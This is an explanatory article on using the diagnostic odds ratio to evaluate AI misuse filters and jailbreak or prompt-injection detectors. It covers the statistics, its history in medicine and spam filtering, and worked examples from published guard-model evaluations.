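# The diagnostic odds ratio for AI misuse classifiers: base rates and zero error counts

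## What is the diagnostic odds ratio, and what does it say about a misuse filter?

The diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) measures how well a test with two possible results separates two groups. It comes from medicine, where the groups are people with and without a disease. It summarizes a test's performance in one number between zero and infinity. A worthless test has a DOR of 1, and higher values mean better separation. The DOR can be calculated for any two-class classifier, including the filters that developers put around AI models to catch harmful use.

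A misuse filter is a classifier, often a small language model, that flags requests to an AI system, or exchanges with it, as harmful. Some filters check the user's request before the main model answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that labels each prompt safe or unsafe and gives the most likely policy category. The application then allows, blocks, reroutes or reviews the prompt. Other filters check the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, argue that screening requests is not enough, because an innocent question about a pesticide's toxicity can lead to an answer that drifts into instructions for making a poison. Their filter scores the answer piece by piece while the main model is still writing, so that the application can cut it off.

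Most filters compute a continuous score and flag whatever scores above a threshold, as Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond AUROC*. An operator can, for instance, run the filter on benign prompts and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more benign ones. Every figure below therefore describes a filter at one threshold and would change at another.

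### The two-by-two table

An evaluator tests a filter by running it on items already labeled harmful or benign, then counting how many of each it flags and how many it lets through. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, and the filter flags 950 of the harmful ones and 20 of the benign ones.

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 true positives (TP) | 20 false alarms (FP) | 970 |
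| Not flagged | 50 misses (FN) | 980 true negatives (TN) | 1,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

FP stands for "false positive" (a false alarm) and FN for "false negative" (a miss). The table does not distinguish between cases in the same cell. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* separates false alarms on prompts close to a policy boundary, such as a question about defensive cybersecurity, from false alarms on ordinary prompts that contain an alarming word. In this table, each of these adds one to FP.

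All the common measures of a filter come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all items | 0.50 |
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.95 |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.02 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.979 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.964 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | detection rate / false alarm rate | 47.5 |
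| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate) | 0.051 |

The base rate, which physicians call prevalence, is the share of harmful items in the set. The detection rate, also called sensitivity, recall or true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags. The false alarm rate is the share of benign items that the filter flags, and medical papers usually give its complement, specificity. The detection rate and the false alarm rate each use only one column of the table. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, uses the top row and therefore both columns. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and it ignores true negatives.

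The likelihood ratios are used to update the odds that a prompt is harmful once the filter has run. A harmful prompt is 47.5 times as likely as a benign one to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the prior odds by 47.5. A harmful prompt is also about a twentieth as likely as a benign one to pass unflagged, so the absence of a flag multiplies the prior odds by 0.051.

No single rate is enough to judge a filter. For example, a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. In *The diagnostic odds ratio*, Glas, Lijmer and colleagues (2003) noted that a medical test with a high detection rate may also have a high false alarm rate, and that no simple rule combines the two into one measure of performance. They proposed using the odds ratio as that measure.

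### Three forms of the same ratio

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Bland and Altman (2000), in *The odds ratio*, use the example of a die, for which the odds of throwing a six are 1 to 5. In the table above, the odds of a flag among harmful prompts are 950 to 50, or 19. Among benign prompts they are 20 to 980, or 1/49. The DOR is the first figure divided by the second:

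DOR = (TP / FN) / (FP / TN) = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

For the example, this gives (950 × 980) / (20 × 50) = 931. The odds of a flag are 931 times as high for a harmful prompt as for a benign one, but the probability of a flag is only 47.5 times as high. This ratio of probabilities is the positive likelihood ratio.

The ratio also follows from the two rates, without the counts. Write D for the detection rate, F for the false alarm rate and H for the number of harmful items. Then TP = D × H and FN = (1 − D) × H, so H cancels from TP / FN and leaves D / (1 − D). The number of benign items cancels from FP / TN in the same way, which is why the base rate does not enter:

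DOR = [D / (1 − D)] × [(1 − F) / F]

In the example, 0.95 / 0.05 is 19 and 0.98 / 0.02 is 49, and their product is again 931. This form is convenient for published results, which often give rates without counts. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports that a small cybersecurity model used as a filter detected 88.9% of the harmful requests in the WildJailbreak set, with a false alarm rate of 6.7%. Those rates give a DOR of about 112.

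The third form divides the likelihood ratios. D / F over (1 − D) / (1 − F) rearranges to the expression above, so

DOR = positive likelihood ratio / negative likelihood ratio

and 47.5 / 0.051 gives 931 once more, apart from rounding. In this form the DOR measures how far a flag and the absence of a flag push the odds apart.

An odds ratio is also the same in both directions, unlike most comparisons of proportions. Bland and Altman show this with data on 11-year-old children. The odds of hay fever were 4.89 times as high in children with eczema as in the others, and the odds of eczema were 4.89 times as high in children with hay fever. The ratios of proportions differed, at 3.91 for hay fever and 4.38 for eczema. For a filter, a DOR of 931 therefore means both that the odds of being flagged are 931 times as high for harmful prompts as for harmless ones, and that the odds of being harmful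 are 931 times as high for flagged prompts as for unflagged ones.

### Range, logarithm and margin of error

A DOR of 1 means that harmful and benign prompts have the same odds of being flagged. A filter that flags 95% of harmful prompts and 95% of benign ones has a DOR of 19 / 19 = 1, despite its high detection rate. A DOR below 1 means that the filter flags benign prompts more readily than harmful ones, which is usually a sign that somebody has swapped the labels. The DOR has no upper limit, and it rises quickly among good filters. If the filter in the earlier example made 10 false alarms instead of 20, its F1 would rise from 0.964 to 0.969 and its DOR from 931 to 1,881.

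This scale is lopsided. Everything worse than chance lies between 0 and 1, and everything better lies between 1 and infinity. Statisticians therefore work with the natural logarithm, on which chance is 0 and a reversal of the labels only changes the sign: the logarithm of 931 is 6.84 and that of 1/931 is −6.84. The logarithm also splits the DOR into a sum, here 2.94 for the harmful prompts (the logarithm of 19) and 3.89 for the benign ones (the logarithm of 49). Its main advantage is statistical. Over repeated samples the odds ratio has a skewed distribution, while its logarithm is approximately normal, as Bland and Altman note, and this makes a margin of error easy to compute. The standard error is

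SE(log DOR) = √(1/TP + 1/FP + 1/FN + 1/TN)

In the example, the four fractions add up to 0.0721, and the square root of that sum gives a standard error of 0.268. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the log DOR of 6.84, from 6.31 to 7.36. Converted back, the interval for the DOR is about 550 to 1,580, which extends further above 931 than below it because the DOR scale is lopsided.

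The width of that interval depends almost entirely on the error counts. The 20 false alarms contribute 0.05 to the sum and the 50 misses contribute 0.02, while the 1,930 correct decisions together contribute 0.002. Because a good filter makes few errors, its DOR can be quite uncertain even when the test set is large. If either error count is zero, neither the DOR nor the interval can be calculated, because both formulas divide by zero.

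### Where the measure comes from

The odds ratio predates its use for tests. Smith and Beh (2012), in *Measuring 'Risk' in Occupational Health Studies*, trace it to the American biostatistician Jerome Cornfield, who worked on smoking and lung cancer. In 1951 he showed that an odds ratio from a case-control study could estimate the relative risk of a disease. Researchers in such a study choose how many people with and without the disease to recruit, so the share of sick people in the sample does not show how common the disease is in the population. An evaluator who collects harmful and benign prompts for a test set is in a similar position. The statistician Ronald Fisher knew the odds ratio as the "cross-product ratio", because the formula multiplies across the table.

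Statisticians who pooled studies of diagnostic tests were already using the logarithm of the DOR in the early 1990s. In 2003, Glas and colleagues recommended the DOR as a general, single indicator of test performance. Their main example compares three ways of finding metastases in the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, in 280 patients with suspected ovarian cancer. The reference labels came from surgery and tissue examination.

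| Imaging test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 69% | 7% | 31 (15–67) |
| CT | 92% | 19% | 51 (17–151) |
| MRI | 95% | 20% | 77 (18–340) |

The rates alone do not rank these tests, since ultrasound missed the most metastases but raised the fewest false alarms. Glas and colleagues concluded that the DORs would have allowed a quick comparison, with MRI as the best performer. The intervals give little support for this, because those for CT and MRI overlap almost completely. They overlap because only 41 of the patients who had an MRI scan had peritoneal metastases, and the scan missed just two of them, a detection rate of 95%. MRI's DOR would have been about 50, level with CT, if it had missed three, and close to 160 if it had missed one. Tempany, Zou and colleagues, who produced the data in *Staging of Advanced Ovarian Cancer* (2000),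 concluded that CT and MRI were equally accurate.

Glas and colleagues recommended the DOR for comparisons in which the balance between misses and false alarms is not of immediate importance, and for meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies. In meta-analysis, the logarithm of the DOR fits directly into regression models that adjust for differences between studies. In a reanalysis of two magnetic resonance techniques for finding blocked arteries, they estimated that one had a DOR 7.5 times as high as the other (interval 2.8 to 22), after adjusting for how the radiologists had processed the images. They advised readers to keep using the two rates when the main purpose of a test is to rule a disease in or out. This advice often applies to misuse filters. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that even a modest false alarm rate can cause significant problems when most inputs are benign.

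### Test sets with different base rates

The DOR is appealing for misuse filters because developers report results on public test sets that differ widely in their share of harmful items.

| Test set | Items | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, test split | 2,853 prompts | 12.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 responses | 16.7% |
| XSTest | 450 prompts | 44.4% |
| BeaverTails, test split | 3,021 responses | 57.4% |
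| AegisSafetyTest | 359 prompts | 64.9% |

The figures for WildGuardTest and BeaverTails are from Lenin and colleagues. Those for AegisSafetyTest and ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot demo, are from *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). *ExpGuard* (2026) gives the composition of XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts to test for needless refusals. *ExpGuard* also uses 239 prompts from HarmBench. All of them are harmful, so they can be used to calculate a detection rate but not a false alarm rate or a DOR.

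These shares depend on how each set was built and labelled, so they are weak evidence of how often real users ask for something harmful. They can also depend on how the evaluator counts the labels. The Breeze Guard evaluation, for instance, counted the Aegis prompts labelled "needs caution" as harmful, and a different choice would have lowered the 64.9%.

*Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) marks precision, F1 and accuracy as dependent on the base rate, but not the detection rate, the false alarm rate, the likelihood ratios or the DOR. If the example filter kept its detection rate of 95% and its false alarm rate of 2% on every set, which is a considerable assumption, its F1 would be about 0.91 at ToxicChat's base rate and about 0.97 at AegisSafetyTest's. Its DOR would be 931 on both.

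## Have filters been evaluated this way, and what do evaluators report now?

Evaluators of spam filters used a measure equivalent to the DOR in 2005. For AI misuse filters, the DOR is a proposal, not established practice. No published evaluation of a misuse filter, a toxicity filter or a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) appears to report one. The nearest case is *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of toxic posts about AI, which gives an odds ratio of 9.23. That ratio compares the odds of a toxic post in two groups of online communities and does not measure the accuracy of the study's toxicity detector.

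### The TREC Spam Track

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested spam filters from 2005 to 2007. Like misuse filters, these filters compared each message's score with a threshold, then sent the message to the inbox or to quarantine. *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2006) reports that the first round tested 53 filters on 318,482 messages from four collections. The base rate of spam was 82% in one person's mail and 11% in another's.

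The TREC 2005 spam track did not report accuracy, the share of messages that a filter sorts correctly. Its organizers, Cormack and Lynam, objected in *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* that tuning a filter for accuracy leads to thresholds that conflict with its purpose. In a related study, *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, they added that accuracy gives nearly equal scores to filters that perform very differently. For instance, a filter with 99.8% accuracy makes twice as many errors as one with 99.9%.

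They still wanted one number that used only the filter's yes-or-no decisions, and they settled on the "logistic average misclassification percentage", or lam%. Write F for the false alarm rate and M for the miss rate, the share of spam that reaches the inbox. The logit of a rate is the logarithm of its odds, log[x / (1 − x)]. Then

lam% = logit⁻¹( [logit(F) + logit(M)] / 2 )

In other words, turn each error rate into odds, average the logarithms of the odds, and turn the result back into a percentage.

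The DOR is already inside this formula. The odds of a false alarm are FP / TN and the odds of a miss are FN / TP. Their product is (FP × FN) / (TP × TN), which is 1 / DOR. Averaging two logarithms is the same as taking the square root of the product, so the averaged odds are 1 / √DOR. Odds of o correspond to a proportion of o / (1 + o), and therefore

lam% = 1 / (1 + √DOR)

written as a percentage. A higher DOR always means a lower lam%, so the two measures put any set of filters in the same order. A worthless filter, with a DOR of 1, has a lam% of 50%. The example filter with a DOR of 931 has a lam% of 3.2%.

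Published counts confirm the formula. According to TREC's *tam*, a results sheet for three filters from Massey University, the filter tamSPAM1 missed 2,162 of 52,790 spam messages and quarantined 103 of 39,399 legitimate ones. Its DOR is about 8,934, the square root of that is 94.5, and 1 / (1 + 94.5) is 1.05%, which matches the lam% on the sheet. The sheet's 95% interval for lam%, 0.95% to 1.15%, also matches the interval calculated from the standard error of the log DOR. This corresponds to a DOR between about 7,300 and 10,900.

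### Equal credit for equal factors

The organizers chose this average because they did not want to decide how many misses one false alarm was worth. Most people would rather see some spam than lose a legitimate message, but how strongly they prefer this depends on the message and on whether they ever check the quarantine. Cormack and Lynam compared the two error rates to a car's deaths per kilometer and its fuel consumption, which a buyer wants to be low but cannot sensibly add together.

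Halving the odds of a false alarm improves lam% as much as halving the odds of a miss, whatever the starting point. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% therefore counts about as much as cutting the miss rate from 20% to 11%. In an ordinary average of the two rates, the second improvement would count about nine times as much as the first.

Two of the Massey filters had similar lam% scores but made different kinds of errors. The lam% was 1.11% for tamSPAM2 (interval 1.04% to 1.18%) and 1.05% for tamSPAM1. However, tamSPAM2 raised 334 false alarms, more than three times as many as tamSPAM1, and missed 763 spam messages, about a third as many. A user who fears losing mail would not consider them equal. Cormack acknowledged that lam% was an attempt to sidestep the dispute over which error matters more.

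The track always reported other figures beside lam%. It gave both error rates, and it gave the area above the ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms over all thresholds. That area is the probability that a random legitimate message gets a higher spam score than a random spam message, so a good filter has a small one. These are some of the results on the public collection, with the DOR added:

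| Filter | False alarm rate | Miss rate | lam% | DOR (approximate) | Area above ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 0.30% | 110,000 | 0.048% |
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.47% | 45,000 | 0.019% |
| crmSPAM3 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 0.63% | 25,000 | 0.042% |
| tamSPAM1 | 0.26% | 4.10% | 1.05% | 8,900 | 0.164% |
| azeSPAM1 | 64.84% | 4.57% | 22.92% | 11 | 28.9% |

Bogofilter led on lam% because its false alarm rate was so low, even though it let through a tenth of the spam. ijsSPAM2 did better on the area above the ROC curve. Cormack considered each summary measure a reasonable estimate of overall performance, but none a definitive way to find the best filter.

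The organizers also cut the public collection into subsets in which the share of spam ranged from 25% to 84%. TREC revealed the correct label after each message, so the filters kept learning, and a different mix could shift the balance of their errors. For lbSPAM1, a version of the open-source filter dbacl, the false alarm rate was 0.16% at the lowest share of spam and 1.68% at the highest, while the miss rate fell from 4.33% to 0.31%. Its lam% stayed between 0.61% and 0.84% across the mixes, which corresponds to DORs between about 27,000 and 14,000. The lam% of crmSPAM2 varied more, from 0.71% to 4.84%.

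A smaller collection, the mail of a person known as S. B., showed that lam% can rank a filter highly even when it lets through most of the spam. Three filters quarantined none of the 6,231 legitimate messages, and with no false alarms the formula gives a lam% of zero however much spam gets through. The organizers evidently replaced the zero false alarm rate with a small number, because the published values fit a rate of 0.005%, or about a third of one message. These filters still took the first three places out of 53 on lam%, although they let through 15%, 44% and 73% of the spam. The one that let through 44% came 49th on the area above the ROC curve.

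Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, compares the next year's filters by the area above the ROC curve alone.

### F1, precision and recall

Papers on harmful content mostly report general machine-learning measures. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of a genre of romance games, calls accuracy, precision, recall and F1 standard practice. Its results also illustrate a long-standing objection to accuracy, which is that it can be high when a detector finds nothing. Few of the study's Reddit posts were toxic, so a detector called COLD was 95% accurate on them with a detection rate of zero.

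Among other recent papers, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), on jailbreak detection, reports accuracy, F1 and the area under the ROC curve. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) adds the Brier score, which measures how far a filter's predicted probabilities are from the true labels. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) adds the miss rate and the false alarm rate, from which a reader could calculate a DOR.

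The results for TWGuard, a misuse filter for Taiwanese users, show how much a DOR can add to these figures and how fragile it can be. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained the filter by adapting Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter, then tested both on 665 prompts, 20% of them harmful. TWGuard had a precision of 0.992, a recall of 0.940, an F1 of 0.965 and a false alarm rate of 0.002. Those rates imply 8 misses among 133 harmful prompts and one false alarm among 532 benign ones.

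| Filter | Misses | False alarms | F1 | DOR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 | 0.676 | 48 (25–90) |
| TWGuard, trained on a balanced mix | 5 | 5 | 0.962 | 2,700 (770–9,500) |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 | 8,300 (1,000–67,000) |

The DORs and intervals calculated from the counts clearly show that TWGuard improved on Llama Guard 3 on this test set, but they don't show which version of TWGuard is better. The two versions have almost equal F1 scores. Their DORs differ by a factor of three, but that gap depends on the difference between one false alarm and five, and the intervals overlap heavily. With one more false alarm, TWGuard's DOR would have been about 4,100.

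The precision figures depend on the harmful share of the test set. Chu and colleagues set that share at 20%, following earlier work on Llama Guard, but it was 7.18% in the full data pool, which they regard as close to real use. At 7.18%, Llama Guard 3's precision would fall from 0.84 to about 0.62, even if its detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

### Detection rates and false alarm rates side by side

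Some evaluators list the two kinds of error separately. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five specialized filters and six general language models on a benchmark called BELLS. They asked the general models simply to say whether a prompt was harmful. For each system they report the detection rate on direct harmful requests, the detection rate on jailbreaks, and the false alarm rate on 330 benign prompts. They also combine these into a BELLS score:

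BELLS score = ¼ × detection rate on jailbreaks + ¼ × detection rate on direct requests + ½ × (1 − false alarm rate)

Like the DOR, this score does not depend on the share of harmful prompts in the test set. However, it is a weighted sum of rates, which the TREC organizers wanted to avoid, and it can separate filters that have similar DORs. On direct requests, GPT-4 had a detection rate of 86.6% and a false alarm rate of 1.5%, while DeepSeek V3 had rates of 76.4% and 0.7%. If the detection rate and the share of benign prompts passed are averaged with equal weight, GPT-4 is clearly ahead, 0.93 to 0.88. The DORs are about 420 for GPT-4 and 460 for DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's lower false alarm rate makes up for its extra misses. This small difference in DOR is not meaningful, since 0.7% of 330 prompts is only two or three false alarms.

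The DOR is undefined for one filter, LLM Guard, because it raised no false alarms. It caught about 80% of the jailbreaks and almost none of the direct requests. (The paper's summary table appears to have these two column headings swapped, judging by its breakdown of direct requests by type of harm.) LLM Guard's BELLS score was 0.700, but a filter that never flags anything would score 0.5.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, put F1 in their main table and the miss and false alarm rates in a chart. They tested 18 filters on 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and on the answers and written-out reasoning language models produced in response. PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 on prompts, 91.2%. It missed 9.6% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of the safe ones, for a DOR of about 94. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best F1 on the models' reasoning, 84.3%. Its miss rate was 13.7% and its false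 alarm rate 15.8%, for a DOR of about 34.

The chart shows which kind of error each filter made more often, which neither F1 nor the DOR does. The ShieldGemma filters erred mostly by flagging safe content, and WildGuard mostly by letting unsafe content through. The DOR multiplies the odds of flagging unsafe content by the odds of passing safe content, so it cannot distinguish these patterns.

### Measures that leave out the base rate on purpose

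Like the DOR, the severity measure in *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) is meant to describe a filter independently of the mix of items in the test set, but it measures how sure the filter is when it misses an attack. Biswas studied three detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. Severity is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability of an attack. It uses only attacks, so adding benign items to the test set cannot change it.

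He set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of benign items on an ordinary test set, then kept that threshold for other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%, while severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00, meaning that the detectors classified the attacks they missed as harmless with almost total confidence. The standard calibration error can hide this because it pools attacks and benign items. One detector had a pooled error of 0.06 on a set of mostly benign documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

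Severity is also hard to measure for strong filters, because it is averaged over misses and is undefined when a detector has none. Biswas does not report it when there are fewer than ten misses. He also reports the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, since severity does not measure how often a detector errs.

### Missing false alarm rates

Many papers do not give a false alarm rate at the threshold they use, so readers cannot calculate a DOR. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses against poisoned documents, which attackers plant where an AI system will retrieve them, and found that 12 gave no false alarm rate at the threshold in use. Misuse filters do a related but different job, so the proportion may not be the same for them. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, write that evaluations of jailbreak and prompt-injection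 detectors, which are closer to misuse filters, often do not disclose the operating point. Tehabsim and colleagues want evaluators to report detection rates at stated, low false alarm rates.

The area under the ROC curve cannot replace the missing figure. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical documents with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones, then ran their own detector on them. The area under the curve was still 0.953, but the miss rate at the threshold in use rose from zero to 98.6%. When they moved the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of clean documents, the detector missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones.

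## Does the value stay the same when the share of harmful requests changes?

It does, provided that the filter's detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same. Suppose an evaluator enlarges a test set so that it holds *a* times as many harmful items and *b* times as many benign ones, and the filter errs on the new items as often as on the old. The harmful column of the table then holds a × TP and a × FN, the benign column holds b × FP and b × TN, and

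DOR = (a × TP × b × TN) / (b × FP × a × FN) = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

Each constant appears once above the line and once below it, so both cancel.

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways in which a dataset can misrepresent a population. The dataset can have the wrong share of each label, or it can leave out certain kinds of case, such as children or elderly people. The proof that the diagnostic odds ratio stays the same covers only the first. If an evaluator drops half of the benign prompts at random, the expected error rates do not change. But test sets from different developers usually also contain different kinds of prompt, which can change the error rates.

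### The same filter at base rates of 50% and 1%

The example filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, it missed 50 harmful prompts and raised 20 false alarms. If the number of benign prompts rises to 99,000, the base rate falls from 50% to 1%. The filter still catches 950 harmful prompts and misses 50, but it now raises 1,980 false alarms and passes 97,020 benign prompts.

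| Measure | 50% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| DOR | 931 | 931 |
| Precision | 0.979 | 0.324 |
| F1 | 0.964 | 0.483 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.930 | 0.549 |
| Accuracy | 0.965 | 0.980 |

Precision falls, and F1 falls with it, because there are now 99 times as many false alarms but the same number of true positives. A flag still multiplies the prior odds by 47.5, but those odds are now 1/99, so the odds after a flag are 0.48, a probability of 32%.

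The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the reference labels and the filter's decisions, with each coded as 0 or 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Its dependence on the base rate is easier to see in another form. Write D and F for the detection and false alarm rates as before, B for the base rate and S for the share of all items that the filter flags. Then

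MCC = (D − F) × √[B(1 − B) / (S(1 − S))]

The first factor is 0.93 on both sets. On the balanced set, the filter flags 48.5% of prompts, close to the 50% that are harmful, so the square root is almost exactly 1. On the other set, it flags 2.9% of prompts although only 1% are harmful, so the square root drops to 0.59.

Accuracy rises slightly, but a filter that flagged nothing would do better still on the second set, with 99%.

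The base rate can also change which of two filters looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges, classifiers that decide whether a model's responses violate a policy. Of 1,000 responses, 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the slightly higher F1, 0.47 to 0.45. If both judges kept their error rates, A would have the higher F1 once violations made up more than about 11% of the set, and on a balanced set it would lead by 0.80 to 0.69. A has the higher DOR whatever the share of violations, 18.6 to 16.0. With only 83 violations, though, that difference is too small to show which judge is better, since the confidence intervals run from 11 to 32 for A and from 10 to 26 for B.

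### The margin of error still depends on the mix

The DOR stays the same when the base rate changes, but its interval widens when one class is small. In a set of 2,000 prompts with a 1% base rate, only 20 are harmful, and the example filter would typically miss one of them and raise about 40 false alarms. The 95% interval would then run from about 120 to 7,100, compared with 550 to 1,580 for the balanced set of the same size. The single miss causes nearly all of the widening, because it adds 1/1 to the sum under the square root, while all four terms added up to 0.07 for the balanced set. Such a test would also have more than a one in three chance of containing no misses.

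Extra benign prompts cannot make up for a shortage of harmful ones. With 1,000 harmful and 99,000 benign prompts, the interval is about 700 to 1,240. That is narrower than on the balanced set, but the 50 misses account for almost all the remaining width, so even a million more benign prompts would barely change it.

### Other measures that do not depend on the base rate

Like the DOR, any measure calculated from the detection rate and the false alarm rate alone does not depend on the share of harmful requests. These measures include the likelihood ratios, Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, 0.93 in the example), and the area under the ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other.

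Some researchers nevertheless advise against using the ROC area when one class is rare, because they think it hides how hard it is to get good precision. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They argue that the area measures how well a model separates two groups, and that how rare a class is differs from how serious the errors are. They add that the usual replacement, the area under a curve of precision against detection rate, depends on the base rate and has no clear interpretation.

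Precision and F1 do not depend on a dataset's base rate if they are calculated for an agreed one. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) lists a standardized precision, D / (D + F), and a standardized F1, 2D / (D + F + 1). These are the values the filter would have on a balanced set, here 0.979 and 0.964. The paper also notes that it is good practice to compare methods on the same dataset, where the base rate is the same for all of them.

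Independence from the base rate is therefore a weak reason to prefer the DOR to Youden's index. Collot and colleagues want a measure of judges that does not depend on the base rate, treats the two labels alike and reflects performance on both classes. The DOR meets all three conditions, but they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of benign items passed, which ranks judges exactly as Youden's index does. They prefer it because they use judges to estimate how often two models break a rule, and the measured difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by Youden's index. A judge with an index of 0.93 would on average turn a true gap of 10 percentage points into 9.3. Glas and colleagues, who did not have this use in mind, found the index hard to interpret and thought the odds ratio might be easier.

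### Scaling the flagged and unflagged rows

The DOR has a further property that the measures above lack. It also stays the same if somebody multiplies the flagged row of the table by one constant, *r*, and the unflagged row by another, *s*:

(r × TP × s × TN) / (r × FP × s × FN) = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

Doubling the flagged row raises the detection rate, because TP doubles while FN stays the same. The filter then appears to catch a larger share of harmful requests than it does. The false alarm rate rises in the same way, and the likelihood ratios, Youden's index and the ROC area also change.

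Yule (1912) made an early argument for a measure with both properties in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*. He imagined a hospital that gives a new remedy to a few patients and then to more and more, while the death rates of treated and untreated patients stay constant. The correlation between treatment and recovery would be weak at first, peak when half of the patients received the remedy, and then weaken again. Yule wrote that anyone who heard this would be "legitimately puzzled". This correlation has the same formula as the MCC.

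His real data came from smallpox patients, some of them vaccinated. He compared the tables by multiplying their rows and columns until half of the patients in each were vaccinated and half recovered. He acknowledged that these proportions would not occur in practice.

| Patients | Odds ratio | Correlation, original table | Correlation, rebalanced table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 19.5 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
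| Leicester | 13.5 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Two London hospitals | 9.2 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Leicester ranks last on the original correlation but second after rebalancing. The epidemic there was mild, and even among unvaccinated patients 88% recovered, so vaccination could not raise the recovery rate by much. Yule used the figures only as an illustration and set sampling error aside. Only two vaccinated patients died in Leicester, so its odds ratio could plausibly be from 3 to 59.

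The correlation in the rebalanced table depends on the odds ratio alone:

(√DOR − 1) / (√DOR + 1)

This coefficient is 0.94 for the example filter. In the filter's rebalanced table, half of the prompts are harmful, the filter flags half of all prompts, and both error rates are 3.2%. The lam% measure from the TREC spam track is the error rate in a filter's rebalanced table, so it is 3.2% here. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) notes that this coefficient and an older one by Yule, (DOR − 1) / (DOR + 1), both always rise with the DOR.

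Rebalancing also shows that any measure that depends on neither the base rate nor the share of items flagged must be the DOR or a function of it, such as its logarithm or lam%. Any table without zeros can be rebalanced this way, and the DOR determines all four proportions in the result. A measure that doesn't change when rows or columns are scaled has the same value before and after rebalancing, so it can depend only on the DOR.

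### Labeling samples of flagged and unflagged traffic

This second property is useful when a company tests a filter on its own traffic. Reviewers cannot label everything, but they need to see flagged items, which include most of the harmful ones, and some unflagged items, to find the misses. It therefore makes sense to sample the two groups at different rates.

Suppose the example filter screens a million requests, 1% of them harmful. Reviewers label a random 10% of the flagged requests and a random 1% of the rest. On average they would find the following:

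| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged requests | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |
| All unflagged requests | 500 | 970,200 | 970,700 |
| Flagged requests reviewed | 950 | 1,980 | 2,930 |
| Unflagged requests reviewed | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |

Someone who treated the reviewed requests as an ordinary test set would calculate a detection rate of 99.5% instead of 95%, a false alarm rate of 16.9% instead of 2%, and a positive likelihood ratio of 5.9 instead of 47.5. But the DOR would still be correct, at (950 × 9,702) / (1,980 × 5) = 931.

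Medical researchers call the distortion in the two rates verification bias. It arises when patients who test positive are more likely to have the definitive examination. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example with 1,000 people, in which doctors examine everyone who tests positive and 10% of those who test negative. The apparent detection rate is 98% when the true one is 80%, and the apparent specificity is 47% when the true one is 90%. His counts give a DOR of 36 for both the apparent and the true rates.

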